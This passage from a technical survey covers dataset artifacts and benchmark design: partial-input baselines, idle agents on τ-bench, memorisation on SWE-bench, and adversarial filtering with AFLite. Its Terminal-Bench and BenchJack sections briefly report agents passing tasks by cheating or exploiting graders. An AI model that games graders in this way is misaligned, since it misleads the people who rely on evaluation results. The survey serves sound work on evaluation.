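Researchers trained two copies of RoBERTa, a standard language model of the time, one on whole SNLI premise-hypothesis pairs and one on hypotheses alone. The first scored 91% and the second 70%. They then picked test examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model got right, and rewrote the premises by hand to change the correct label without changing the hypothesis. A model that reads only the hypothesis can't detect this change. In one example, the original premise has a girl walking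 an ox through a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert. In the new premise, she sits on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, which entails the same hypothesis.

Srikanth and Rudinger wrote 50 examples for each of the six possible changes of label. The full model got between 76% and 90% right for five of them, and 42% right when a neutral hypothesis became an entailment. A word-counting model that saw both sentences got only 16% right overall. The full model clearly used the premise, but it did not consistently score above 70%, as Srikanth and Rudinger's summary has it. Perhaps it did rely on the artifact when neutral became entailment. Neutral hypotheses tend to contain an extra detail, and the model may have learned to treat such details as unsupported even when the premise states them.

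In another 300 examples, from a related task about whether new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion, the full model got about 75% right. A high hypothesis-only score therefore shows that a model can do well on the dataset without using the premise, but it takes a separate test to find out whether a given model ignores the premise.

A low score proves less. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial dataset in which they planted one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two words together determine the label:

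| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so the code word in one sentence reveals nothing about the label. Neither a hypothesis-only model nor a premise-only model would detect the code, but a model that sees both sentences can get every label from the two code words without understanding any English.

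Feng and colleagues found something similar in real data. They trained BERT, another standard model, on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it got 70.1% right. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples BERT had missed. In one of these missed examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The label is contradiction, and the training examples that BERT represented most similarly included children smiling at a camera.

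Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact because the extra word seems useless to a person. Their reason is debatable, since people tend to smile for cameras, and a reader who had to guess might use that fact too. Either way, the hypothesis-only test missed a clue that a model can find when it sees one more word. A low score on such a test shows only that one model found no usable pattern in one part of the input.

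### Agents without a camera or an instruction

The first agents tested this way answered questions about simulated houses. In the embodied question answering dataset (EQA), an agent with a first-person camera starts somewhere in a house and gets a question such as "What color is the car?" It must find the car to see its color.

*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that answer questions about a house without entering it. One method looks up the same question in the training set and gives its most common answer there. It got 48.5% right, compared with 17.2% for always giving the most common answer in the dataset. The best existing agent did better than this lookup when it started ten steps from the object (53.6%), but worse when it started fifty steps away (44.3%).

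The lookup works because all but six of the 933 test questions also occur in the training set, and because a question tends to have the same answer in different houses. EQA's designers had already removed the questions with the most predictable answers. *Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) reports that many of the remaining questions still have one answer that is about as common as all the others combined, such as grey for the color of a bathtub.

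Thomason and colleagues tested question answering separately from navigation. They gave a model the question and the last five camera images from the correct route, then retrained it with only one of the two. For IQUAD, a dataset of questions about whether an object is present in a simulated room, how many there are, or where they are, they replaced the camera images with a complete map of the objects.

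| Model's input | EQA | IQUAD |
|---|---|---|
| Question and view | 64.0% | 88.3% |
| Question only | 48.8% | 41.7% |
| View only | 44.2% | 43.5% |
| Majority answer | 19.8% | 41.7% |

On IQUAD, models given only one half of the input perform poorly. IQUAD generates its rooms at random, so the same question has different answers in different rooms. The full model scores 88.3%, which rules out the explanation that the model was too weak to learn the task. IQUAD and EQA differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that randomising the starting state removes the kind of artifact that EQA's filtering did not remove.

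The results for navigation were less clear. In the Room-to-Room dataset, an agent follows written directions through photographs of real buildings. Thomason and colleagues found that in unfamiliar buildings, an agent without vision reached the goal in 22.1% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for the full agent. When the agents followed their own choices during training instead of always staying on the correct path, the full agent's success rate rose to 21.8%, and that of the agent without vision fell to 13.9%. The task was the same in both experiments, so part of the first result came from how the agents were trained.

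*Are You Looking?* (Hu, Fried and colleagues, 2019) repeated the test with two stronger agents. Without vision, one improved from 29.0% to 35.2% in unfamiliar buildings, and the other fell only from 40.5% to 39.7%. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulator. The agent jumps between fixed viewpoints and knows which jumps are possible, so if the directions are to turn left at the couch and there is only one left turn, it doesn't have to see the couch. The researchers also suspect that the agents had memorised what the 61 training buildings looked like.

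Agents with equal scores can succeed on different cases. When Hu and colleagues combined a sighted agent with a blind one by averaging their preferences for each move, the pair reached 46.9%, compared with 41.0% for two blind agents and 43.5% for two sighted ones. Vision therefore helped on some routes but hurt on others. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which compares judging models with simple predictors, reports gains (cases only the full model gets right) separately from losses (cases only the simple predictor gets right). The difference in accuracy is gains minus losses, so a difference of zero could mean that the two agree on every case or on hardly any.

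A later benchmark, VLN-CE, put Room-to-Room's routes into a continuous space, where an agent moves a quarter of a metre or turns 15 degrees at a time. A route takes about 56 actions, compared with four to six jumps between fixed viewpoints in the original. In unfamiliar buildings, the basic agent reached the goal 20% of the time and a blind agent, which had no camera input, never did. This supports the idea that the fixed viewpoints had leaked information about the route. But an agent that never received the directions still succeeded 17% of the time, so the new simulator had removed one shortcut and left another that testing only the blind agent would have missed.

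The same tests can be uninformative when a task is too hard. In ALFRED, a benchmark of household chores, agents without vision or without language completed almost nothing, but even the full agents of the time completed at most 4% of the chores in familiar rooms and about 0.5% in new ones, so there was hardly any success to explain. Results on single steps were more informative. In new rooms, the agent scored 86% at heating an object without language and 88% with it, presumably because a microwave has few uses besides heating.

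### Agents that do nothing

The easiest partial-input test for a language agent is to have it take no actions. Zhu and colleagues found that an idle agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. The tasks it passed all call for a refusal, which leaves the database unchanged, so the grader can't distinguish an agent that read the rules from one that read nothing.

They also found that 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks accept any answer that includes the right text, however much other text it includes. An agent that changes nothing and outputs the whole database would therefore pass 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, the latter being the sum of the two retail figures. These numbers are for the original τ-bench. It would cost almost nothing to run the idle agent on a later version and see whether the flaw is still there.

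The idle agent ignores the entire input, so it is more like a majority-class baseline than a hypothesis-only one. The correction for lucky guesses applies here too. Suppose an agent passes 60% of the airline tasks, including all of the 38% that need no action. Its pass rate on the remaining 62% is (60 − 38)/62, or about 35%.

Real agents can fail some of the tasks that need no action. The GPT-4o agent scored 35%, less than the idle agent, so it must have failed some of them, presumably by making changes that the rules forbid. If only 30 of the 60% agent's points came from these tasks, its rate on the others would be 30/62, or 48%. Reporting the two groups of tasks separately is better than correcting the total.

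WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites, has a similar flaw. Some of its questions have no answer, and the model that grades them accepts an empty reply. To help designers find such problems, Zhu and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from their own experience and a study of 17 benchmarks. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting, and a benchmark gets one point for each item it satisfies. Its items include a solver that automatically completes every task, a review of surprising results in pilot runs, and published scores for trivial agents. SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and τ-bench all lacked scores for trivial agents.

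Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench led to repairs that reduced the overestimate of agents' success by 33 percentage points. Part of this reduction came from trial runs, in which agents passed one type of attack so consistently that Zhu and colleagues suspected a bug and found one.

But a checklist depends on the judgement of whoever fills it in. Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench's idle agent as their example of a task-validity failure, yet τ-bench satisfied all ten items on task validity. They caught the flaw under outcome validity instead, deducting points for goal states that are too easy to reach. Running the idle agent doesn't require anyone to decide which item applies.

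### Coding tasks without the code

The closest thing to a hypothesis-only test for a coding agent is to show it the issue but hide the program. Sometimes the issue contains the solution. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) describes a SWE-bench task that asks for a way to reverse an ordered set, and the issue includes the code to do it. Smaller hints may also help. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 61 bugs that models had fixed and found that 35 of the issues described a specific case that triggers the bug. Among 25 bugs that models failed to fix, and whose fixes they had not seen before, none of the issues suggested a solution. However, 15 of those 25 required changes to several files, so hints were not the only difference between the two groups.

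A model may also know the answer from training. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified. Human experts split each issue into pieces, from general to specific, and showed them to a model one at a time along with the task's identifier. The model had no access to the program, the tests or the fix. After each piece, the experts checked whether the model had produced task details it had not been given.

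Every model tested showed clear signs of recall, such as naming the right file or explaining the repair, on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, the model reproduced part of the actual fix or its tests. The experts had to judge what counts as recall, and a good programmer who knows a project might also guess the right file from a clear issue, but guessing is a much less plausible explanation for reproducing lines of the fix.

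Chen and colleagues then tested how much agents depend on this familiarity. They gave the agents full access to disguised versions of the programs. The largest change was to rename files, functions and classes consistently, so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite" wherever it appeared. They also reworded the issue, reordered the code within files and rewrote some passages without changing what the code does. Software translated the names in the agent's commands back to the originals, and the grader ran the usual tests.

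| Model | Pass rate, original | Pass rate, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Chen and colleagues tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its figures aren't comparable with the others. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2 points. Chen and colleagues classified the extra actions of two models and found that more than 80% went into exploring the program. On one task in Django, a popular web framework, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

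The agents still passed most of the tasks they had passed before, although the recall test had found signs of memorization in about two thirds of the tasks. Srikanth and Rudinger found the same pattern with sentence pairs, where models could have relied on a shortcut but mostly did not. In both cases, the partial-input score overstates how much a model that sees the full input depends on the shortcut.

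The lower scores could also mean that the disguised programs are harder to understand. "LedgerSuite" is a poor name for a set of database queries, and it would slow down a human programmer too. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It passed 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This only slightly favours memory as the explanation. If the model had lost the same proportion of its passes as on the older tasks, it would have solved only four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide that difference.

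Researchers have also withheld images from coding agents. *SWE-PolyVision* (2026) contains 92 software tasks whose images are meant to be part of the diagnosis. Across eleven models, access to the images changed which tasks succeeded but did not always improve results. As with the navigation agents, a lack of improvement could mean that the text is sufficient or that the models use images poorly.

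The original procedure requires training a new model on the reduced input, but none of these experiments on coding agents did this, because training a large model for every test would be very expensive. An agent without the code may therefore fail because it has never had to work that way, even if the tasks are full of clues that it could learn to use. It may also succeed from general knowledge or memory rather than from a clue in the tasks. An agent with tools may also be able to recover what was removed, for example by reading the information in a missing screenshot from a file, whereas a sentence-pair model can't recover a missing premise.

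### Failures labelled by position

The closest parallel to the hypothesis-only result comes from datasets of failed rollouts. Each log has a label marking the step where the agent went wrong, and a model has to find that step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares models on this task with rules that use only a step's position in the log.

The researchers could verify a decisive step by replaying the rollout in only 11.1% of the τ-bench failures. In the others, the label follows a convention and nearly always marks the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that picks the last step is nearly always right. On the airline tasks, the best possible scores from position alone were 88% and 67% for two agents built on Llama models. Among failures with a verified step, predicting from position was hardly better than guessing.

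This is an annotation artifact in the strict sense. It arose in the part of agent research that most resembles older dataset work, where the logs are fixed and each one has a label.

### The untouched start and the reference solution

Designers can prevent the idle-agent flaw with a rule that Tencent's Hy Frontier Team applied to its training tasks for desktop agents in *UI-Mate* (2026). If R is the grader, E₀ the starting state and E* the state after a reference solution, then every task must satisfy

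R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1.

A grader that passes the unmodified starting state rewards doing nothing, and one that rejects the reference solution will probably also reject good work from agents. SWE-bench applied a similar check, keeping only issues with a test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

τ-bench's refusal tasks break the first half of the rule, since their starting state is also their goal. A designer who wants to keep such tasks has to grade something besides the database, for example whether the agent looked up the order and gave the customer the right reason. The second half of the rule is worth rechecking over time. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, and had lowered one agent's score on them by 28 points. Rerunning a reference solution would have exposed the problem.

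A bad grader can still satisfy both halves. If the shoe shop's grader checks only that some exchange is on record, the untouched database scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1, but an exchange of the wrong shoes also scores 1. The person or model that writes the reference solution may also overlook what the grader fails to check. *UI-Mate* therefore adds two more checks. The grader must reject a successful result that has been spoiled in a plausible way, such as by exchanging a different order, and it must accept a result that reaches the goal by a different legitimate route.

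A designer can apply these tests to most sets of agent tasks by withholding one thing at a time:

| What to withhold | How to run the test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Grade the untouched starting state, which must score 0 | Tasks that an idle agent passes, as in τ-bench |
| Instruction | Give the agent the starting state and tools but no request | Tasks so alike that a routine is enough, as on many VLN-CE routes |
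| Observation | Hide the screen, images or files, and block other ways to read them | Answers that follow from the wording or from what is usual, as in EQA, or an agent that uses its observations poorly |
| Tools | Have the model answer from the instruction alone | Instructions that contain the solution, or solutions that the model remembers |
| Familiar names | Rename files and functions without changing what the program does | Passes that depend on recognising a known program |
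| Nothing | Grade the reference solution, which must score 1 | Broken tasks, or graders that reject correct work |

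## Filtering out the examples a simple model can predict

A partial-input baseline can only reveal artifacts, while adversarial filtering removes them by deleting or replacing the examples that a chosen model predicts too easily. Researchers don't have to know what the artifact is, so the method can catch patterns nobody has noticed. However, a model may also predict an example easily because it has the ability under test, and the filter can't distinguish that from a shortcut.

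### Wrong answers chosen to fool a model

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to build a multiple-choice test of common sense. Each question gives the beginning of a video caption and asks which of four endings comes next. In one, a woman on stage sits down at a piano, and the right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. People who write wrong answers leave artifacts, as SNLI had shown, so a language model wrote the wrong endings instead. It produced 1,023 candidates for each caption, and a filter chose among them.

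The filter worked in rounds. Each round split the questions at random and trained a group of simple classifiers on 80% of them to tell real endings from machine-written ones, using clues such as length and word choice. In the other 20%, it replaced up to two easily recognised wrong endings per question with candidates that the classifiers rated as more likely to be real. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. After crowd workers checked the results, the dataset had 113,000 questions. People scored 88% on them, and the best models of the time scored less than 60%.

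BERT soon reached 86.7%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the endings alone, and it still scored 74.8%, where guessing would give 25%. It scored 60.4% when the words in each ending were also shuffled. The machine-written endings evidently used words differently from the real ones, in ways that the original filter's classifiers were too simple to detect.

Even when BERT itself was the filter, its accuracy on endings from the old language model never fell below about 75%, presumably because all the candidates shared a style it could recognize. With endings from GPT, a newer language model, its accuracy fell below 30%. Zellers and colleagues therefore used BERT and GPT together to build HellaSwag, a set of 70,000 questions that also draws on how-to articles. People scored 95.6% on it, and BERT, the best model tested, scored 47.3%. This kind of filter removes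 only the artifacts that its own models can detect, and only if some of the available replacements lack them.

### How AFLite works

SWAG's method needs a supply of replacement answers and has to retrain its models in every round. AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, only deletes examples and trains only very simple classifiers, so it works on almost any labelled dataset. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, introduced it, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. On SNLI, it works as follows:

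1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the sentence pairs and set those pairs aside. Use the trained model to turn every other pair into a list of numbers, its features, which stay fixed from then on.
2. Draw 50,000 pairs at random and train a linear classifier on their features. Such a classifier chooses a label by adding up the features with different weights. Have it predict the labels of all the pairs it wasn't trained on. Do this 64 times with new random draws.
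3. Give each pair i a predictability score, p(i) = (correct predictions of i) / (all predictions of i), counting only classifiers that weren't trained on i.
4. Delete the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, but none with a score below 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining pairs. Stop when fewer than 10,000 pairs reach 0.75, or when the dataset has shrunk to a size chosen in advance.

Here is an invented example with six pairs, ten predictions per pair in each round, and at most two deletions per round. (In reality, one deletion among thousands of pairs would hardly affect the other scores.)

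| Hypothesis | Label | Round 1 | Round 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is awake | contradiction | 1.0 | | deleted in round 1 |
| A cat is sleeping | contradiction | 0.9 | | deleted in round 1 |
| A person is outdoors | entailment | 0.8 | 0.8 | deleted in round 2 |
| Nobody is holding a ball | contradiction | 0.8 | 0.5 | kept |
| The man is a teacher | neutral | 0.4 | 0.4 | kept |
| Nobody is wearing a coat | entailment | 0.1 | 0.3 | kept |

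Four pairs reach 0.75 in the first round, but the filter deletes only the top two. Deleting "Nobody is awake" leaves the classifiers with less evidence linking "nobody" to contradiction, so the score of "Nobody is holding a ball" drops to 0.5 and the filter keeps that pair. In the second round, only one pair reaches 0.75. The filter deletes it and then stops, because fewer than two pairs reached the threshold.

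Working in rounds removes enough examples to weaken a pattern without removing every example that fits it. Le Bras and colleagues also tried using a single model to identify the most predictable pairs and deleting them all at once. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining pairs, compared with 62.6% on a set of the same size from the full procedure, so the simpler version had left more of the easy patterns in place.

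The features come from both sentences, so the hypothesis "A person is outdoors" may have a high score because its general words suggest entailment, or because RoBERTa correctly matched it to a premise about a man on a beach. AFLite deletes the pair in either case.

Some of the questions that AFLite removed from WinoGrande show how hard it can be to tell an artifact from the common sense a test is meant to measure. The questions come in "twins", two nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. In one pair, a monkey loves to play with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. The twin replaces "exciting" with "dull", which changes the answer from the balls to the blocks. Sakaguchi and colleagues consider this an artifact because a model can match the positive word to the thing described positively. But someone who uses common sense, reasoning that monkeys play with what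 excites them, gets the same answer. AFLite kept 12,282 of about 47,000 questions, and about a third of those no longer had their twin.

### Effects on SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues first tested AFLite on artificial data in which they had planted artifacts. The task was to say which of several concentric rings a point belonged to. A linear classifier can't separate the rings, but the researchers gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the answer. With the rings furthest apart, the linear classifier scored 83.5% before filtering and 50.7%, about chance, afterwards. The score of a more flexible classifier, which can learn the rings, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. Here the filter removed most of the planted artifact and left the task solvable.

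Nobody knows every artifact in SNLI, so the researchers tested whether filtering the training data produced a better model. They ran AFLite until 182,000 of the 550,000 training pairs were left, then trained RoBERTa separately on those pairs, on all the pairs, and on a random 182,000. They tested each model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that treat overlapping words as a sign of entailment. For example, "The lawyer paid the actor" doesn't entail "The actor paid the lawyer", although the words are the same. In HANS's subsequence cases, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, like "the actor smiled" in "The lawyer near the actor smiled". In its constituent cases, the hypothesis is a complete clause within the premise, like "the actor slept" in "If the actor slept, the lawyer left". The table gives accuracy on pairs where the premise doesn't entail the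 hypothesis.

| HANS cases | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

The filtered set gave the best results on all three, with a third of the data. This makes sense because many of the deleted pairs were entailments that repeat the premise, such as "A man smiles" for a premise about a man smiling behind a food stand. The constituent result is the least certain because it varied widely between training runs.

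However, filtering lowered accuracy on a test of predicate-argument structure (who did what to whom) from 72.6% to 69.9%. This may be because some of the deleted pairs were easy but useful for learning this skill.

Le Bras and colleagues made a harder benchmark by filtering SNLI more strictly, down to 92,000 training pairs, and filtering the evaluation pairs too. The well-known fall in accuracy from about 92% to 62% comes from this version.

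| | Original SNLI | Random 92,000 for training | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Having less training data explains only about four points of RoBERTa's 30-point drop. The hypothesis-only score shows that the filter weakened the known artifacts. It is unclear how much of them remains, because the filtered set has many more neutral pairs than contradictions, so always guessing "neutral" would be right more than a third of the time.

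People also scored 10 points lower, so artifacts don't fully explain the drop. Some of the surviving labels are doubtful, because AFLite removes an incorrect label only if an artifact predicts it. In one pair that AFLite kept, an older gentleman is speaking at a podium, and the hypothesis that a man is giving a speech is labeled "neutral", though many readers would call it an entailment. AFLite did delete another doubtful pair, in which a dog catching a treat supposedly contradicts the hypothesis that the cat isn't catching one. The word "cat", a known clue to contradiction, probably made that label easy to predict.

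### Objections to filtered test sets

Filtering with one model could produce a test that is unfair to that model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by filtering the evaluation sets of four datasets with each of 18 models. Nearly every model ranked several places lower on the sets it had filtered, and none ranked higher. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model did the filtering.

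Phang and colleagues note that the rankings are unstable partly because the scores are so low. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. When all the scores are close to chance, a few lucky answers can reorder the models.

Filtering also makes a dataset harder for models other than the one used to filter it. In Le Bras and colleagues' results, BERT scored 61.8% on SNLI filtered with its own features and 57.0% on the version filtered with RoBERTa's. BERT was also the best model on HellaSwag, even though it had been used as the filter. On SNLI, however, BERT trailed RoBERTa by 9.6 points on the version filtered with BERT's features and by 5.6 on the other, which fits an extra penalty for the filtering model. Comparisons that include the filtering model or its close relatives are therefore suspect.

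Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filters left a larger share of examples on which the five human annotators disagreed. These examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues suggest that they could be valuable if models had to predict the spread of human answers, but ordinary accuracy counts only the majority label. Combining several filtering models might be less unfair to any one of them, but it wouldn't help with disputed labels, which every filter tended to keep.

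Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to the method more fundamentally. They argue that a benchmark should cover all the skills a task requires, while filtering can remove the skills that the filtering model has already mastered. If that model handles negation well but is bad with numbers, the filtered set may barely test negation. A new model that is good with numbers but very bad at negation would then get an excellent score without being better than the old one, and researchers would have an incentive to build more like it. Bowman and Dahl point out that one could build a benchmark for any imperfect model entirely from examples it gets wrong. Gururangan and colleagues' "hard" examples were such a benchmark for fastText.

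This objection is convincing for test sets, especially when filtering deletes whole examples. It applies less to SWAG's method, which replaces wrong answers and so keeps most of the situations. It also doesn't count against filtering a training set if the resulting model does better on independent tests, as RoBERTa did on HANS. Bowman and Dahl would rather improve a test set's design, labels and size directly. Phang and colleagues consider filtering workable, but recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to judge how hard the filtered set is.

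### Dropping the tasks that a weak agent passes

AFLite can't be applied directly to most agent tasks, because it has to predict a label that many examples share. The result of an agent task, such as a repaired program or an updated database, is correct only for that task. A classifier could at most predict a coarse choice, such as whether the shoe shop should grant an exchange.

The closest common practice is to run an agent on each task and drop the tasks it passes. Benchmark designers have a strong reason to do this, because a new benchmark has to leave room for improvement. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines 555 tasks that were submitted for the third version of Terminal-Bench but not included. The most common reason for leaving a task out was that it was too easy.

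Suppose a designer has 100 tasks. Eighty are sound, 50 of them easy and 30 hard. Another 12 are exploitable, so an agent can pass them without doing the work, and eight are impossible to pass because of a mistake. A weak agent passes 45 of the easy tasks and three of the exploitable ones, and the designer drops all 48.

| Type of task | Before | Dropped | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
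| Easy and sound | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| Hard and sound | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30% | 58% |
| Exploitable | 12 | 3 | 9 | 12% | 17% |
| Unpassable | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8% | 15% |

The set is now harder, as intended, but a third of it is flawed instead of a fifth. In general, if the agent passes a share P of all tasks and a share Q of the tasks with some flaw, that flaw's share of the set changes by a factor of

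(1 − Q) / (1 − P).

It rises whenever Q is smaller than P. For unpassable tasks, Q is zero, so dropping passed tasks always increases their share. The share of exploitable tasks can rise or fall. Here it rises, because the agent passes 25% of them and 48% of all tasks. If the agent had passed nine of the 12, their share would have fallen from 12% to 6.5%, while the unpassable share would have risen to 17%.

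Filtering removes shortcuts only if the filtering agent finds them easier than the real work. This assumption was reasonable for linear classifiers on SNLI, which can pick up a telltale word but can't do much reasoning. It is much less safe for agents, because finding a flaw in a grader can take more skill than doing an easy task. A better filter would be an agent that can pass only by a shortcut, such as the idle agent that Zhu and colleagues ran on τ-bench. Dropping the tasks this agent passes would keep the easy, sound tasks, except those where doing nothing is correct.

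### Flaws among the tasks that agents fail

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), provides the best evidence that filtering by difficulty concentrates flaws. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built the same way as SWE-bench. Two language models compared every check in the hidden tests with the issue's text. If either model flagged a check as possibly rejecting correct work, coding agents had to confirm the flaw by writing a reasonable fix that follows the issue but fails the test.

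Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejects a correct fix. In one, the fix must add a warning whose wording the issue doesn't specify, and the test accepts only the original programmer's wording. Agents can sometimes guess that wording, so some of these tasks can still be passed.

Zhang and colleagues had a nine-billion-parameter model attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those it never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The models that judged the tests hadn't seen these results. With human labels from another study, the figures were 61% and 21%.

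By their counts, 142 of the 512 tasks in this sample (28%) have a test that rejects correct fixes. A difficulty filter that dropped every task the model solved at least once would leave 77 tasks, 57 of which (74%) have such a test. That is a much larger increase than in the invented set.

The opposite flaw, a test that accepts wrong fixes, showed no such pattern. Zhang and colleagues examined fixes that had passed, and counted one as wrong only if they could run a script showing that it broke something that had worked before. About 26% of passing fixes were wrong by this strict standard. The share stayed between 19% and 36% regardless of how many times, from one to eight, the model solved a task. So there is good evidence that filtering by difficulty concentrates tasks that reject correct work, but no good evidence that it concentrates tasks with loose tests.

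Results from Terminal-Bench are similar. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues studied 639 tasks submitted for the benchmark's third version, including 125 that no agent had passed without cheating. They checked what happened when each task's reference solution ran, how often the software environment had failed, and whether agents had got past the grader by cheating.

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reference solution passes and no flaw found | 78 |
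| Reference solution fails | 14 |
| Failures of the environment explain at least half of the failed attempts | 8 |
| Passable only by an exploit | 4 |
| Too little evidence | 21 |

At least 26 of the 125 (21%) are therefore defective. Some of the 78 in the top row may be defective too, because the reference solution for 53 of them had run only once, and one success doesn't show that the grader would accept other correct solutions.

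Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also report average pass rates for rejected submissions, grouped by reasons that a language model assigned from the reviewers' discussions. Agents passed 64% of attempts at tasks rejected as too easy, 41% at tasks whose graders could be cheated, 18% at broken or unpredictable tasks, and 17% at ambiguous ones. A designer who removed only tasks with high pass rates would keep most of the broken and ambiguous tasks and some of the exploitable ones.

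Filtering out flawed tasks has the opposite effect on scores from filtering out easy ones. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used a language-model agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major flaws in 25.7% of the tasks. Removing the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 raised average scores by 9.9% and 9.6% and changed the ranking of models. The flagged tasks were thus mostly ones that models failed, which is partly true by definition, since a major flaw was one that makes a task unsolvable.

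The auditing agent found only 14 of the 21 problems that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had independently corrected. Still, these results suggest that a difficulty filter tends to keep tasks that a flaw filter would remove, because many of the tasks that agents fail are too flawed to use. The closest equivalent in text datasets is the examples with disputed labels that survived AFLite.

### Repairing tasks instead of dropping them

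Filtering by difficulty needs only a pass or a fail for each task, whereas repair requires someone to work out what is wrong, but repair can preserve the sound tasks. In the invented set of 100, suppose an audit finds 15 of the 20 flawed tasks, and the designer repairs five and drops ten. The remaining 90 tasks include all 80 sound ones, and only five of the 90 (6%) are flawed, compared with 17 of 52 (33%) after the difficulty filter.

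Zhang and colleagues repaired tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue and leaving the tests alone. A repair counted only if it didn't give away the solution and the task then passed a repeat of the whole audit. Of 588 attempted repairs, 184 succeeded, and they removed the other tasks. On the repaired tasks, the model's average number of successes in eight attempts rose by 2.1. In one case, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven, so the task had been badly described rather than hard.

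They then trained the same model on 512 original tasks or on 512 audited ones of equal average difficulty. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks, while selecting the original tasks by pass rate gave no such gain. Only 42 of the audited tasks had a repaired description, so this is mainly evidence for removing flawed tasks after an audit and doesn't show whether repair is better than removal.

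Tests that accept wrong fixes are harder to repair, because each new test catches only the errors that somebody thought of. Zhang and colleagues added 493 tests to 143 tasks, which caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes that had been passing. Training with the stricter tests made no detectable difference to benchmark scores. But those benchmarks also accept some wrong fixes, so they couldn't have shown whether the model was writing fewer of them.

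Repair can go much further when the flaw is in the grading system as a whole. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a system called BenchJack to alternate automated audits with patches, which cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to under 10% on four benchmarks. Patches did not hold on benchmarks with deeper design flaws, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

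## Mapping tasks by how a model learns them

A difficulty filter scores each task by one agent's pass rate at one moment. But the pass rate changes as the agent trains, and two tasks with the same score today may have very different histories. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) uses such histories to draw data maps, which plot every training example by how confidently and how steadily a model gets it right.

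### Confidence and variability

Training usually goes through a dataset several times, and each round is called an epoch. After each epoch e, the researchers record the probability pₑ that the model gives to the correct label yᵢ* of example i. Over E epochs, the example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities,

μᵢ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(yᵢ* | xᵢ),

and its variability is their standard deviation,

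σᵢ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(yᵢ* | xᵢ) − μᵢ)²].

A coarser measure, correctness, is the share of epochs in which the model gives the right label the highest probability. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 over five epochs. Its confidence is 0.6, its variability is 0.28 and its correctness is 3/5.

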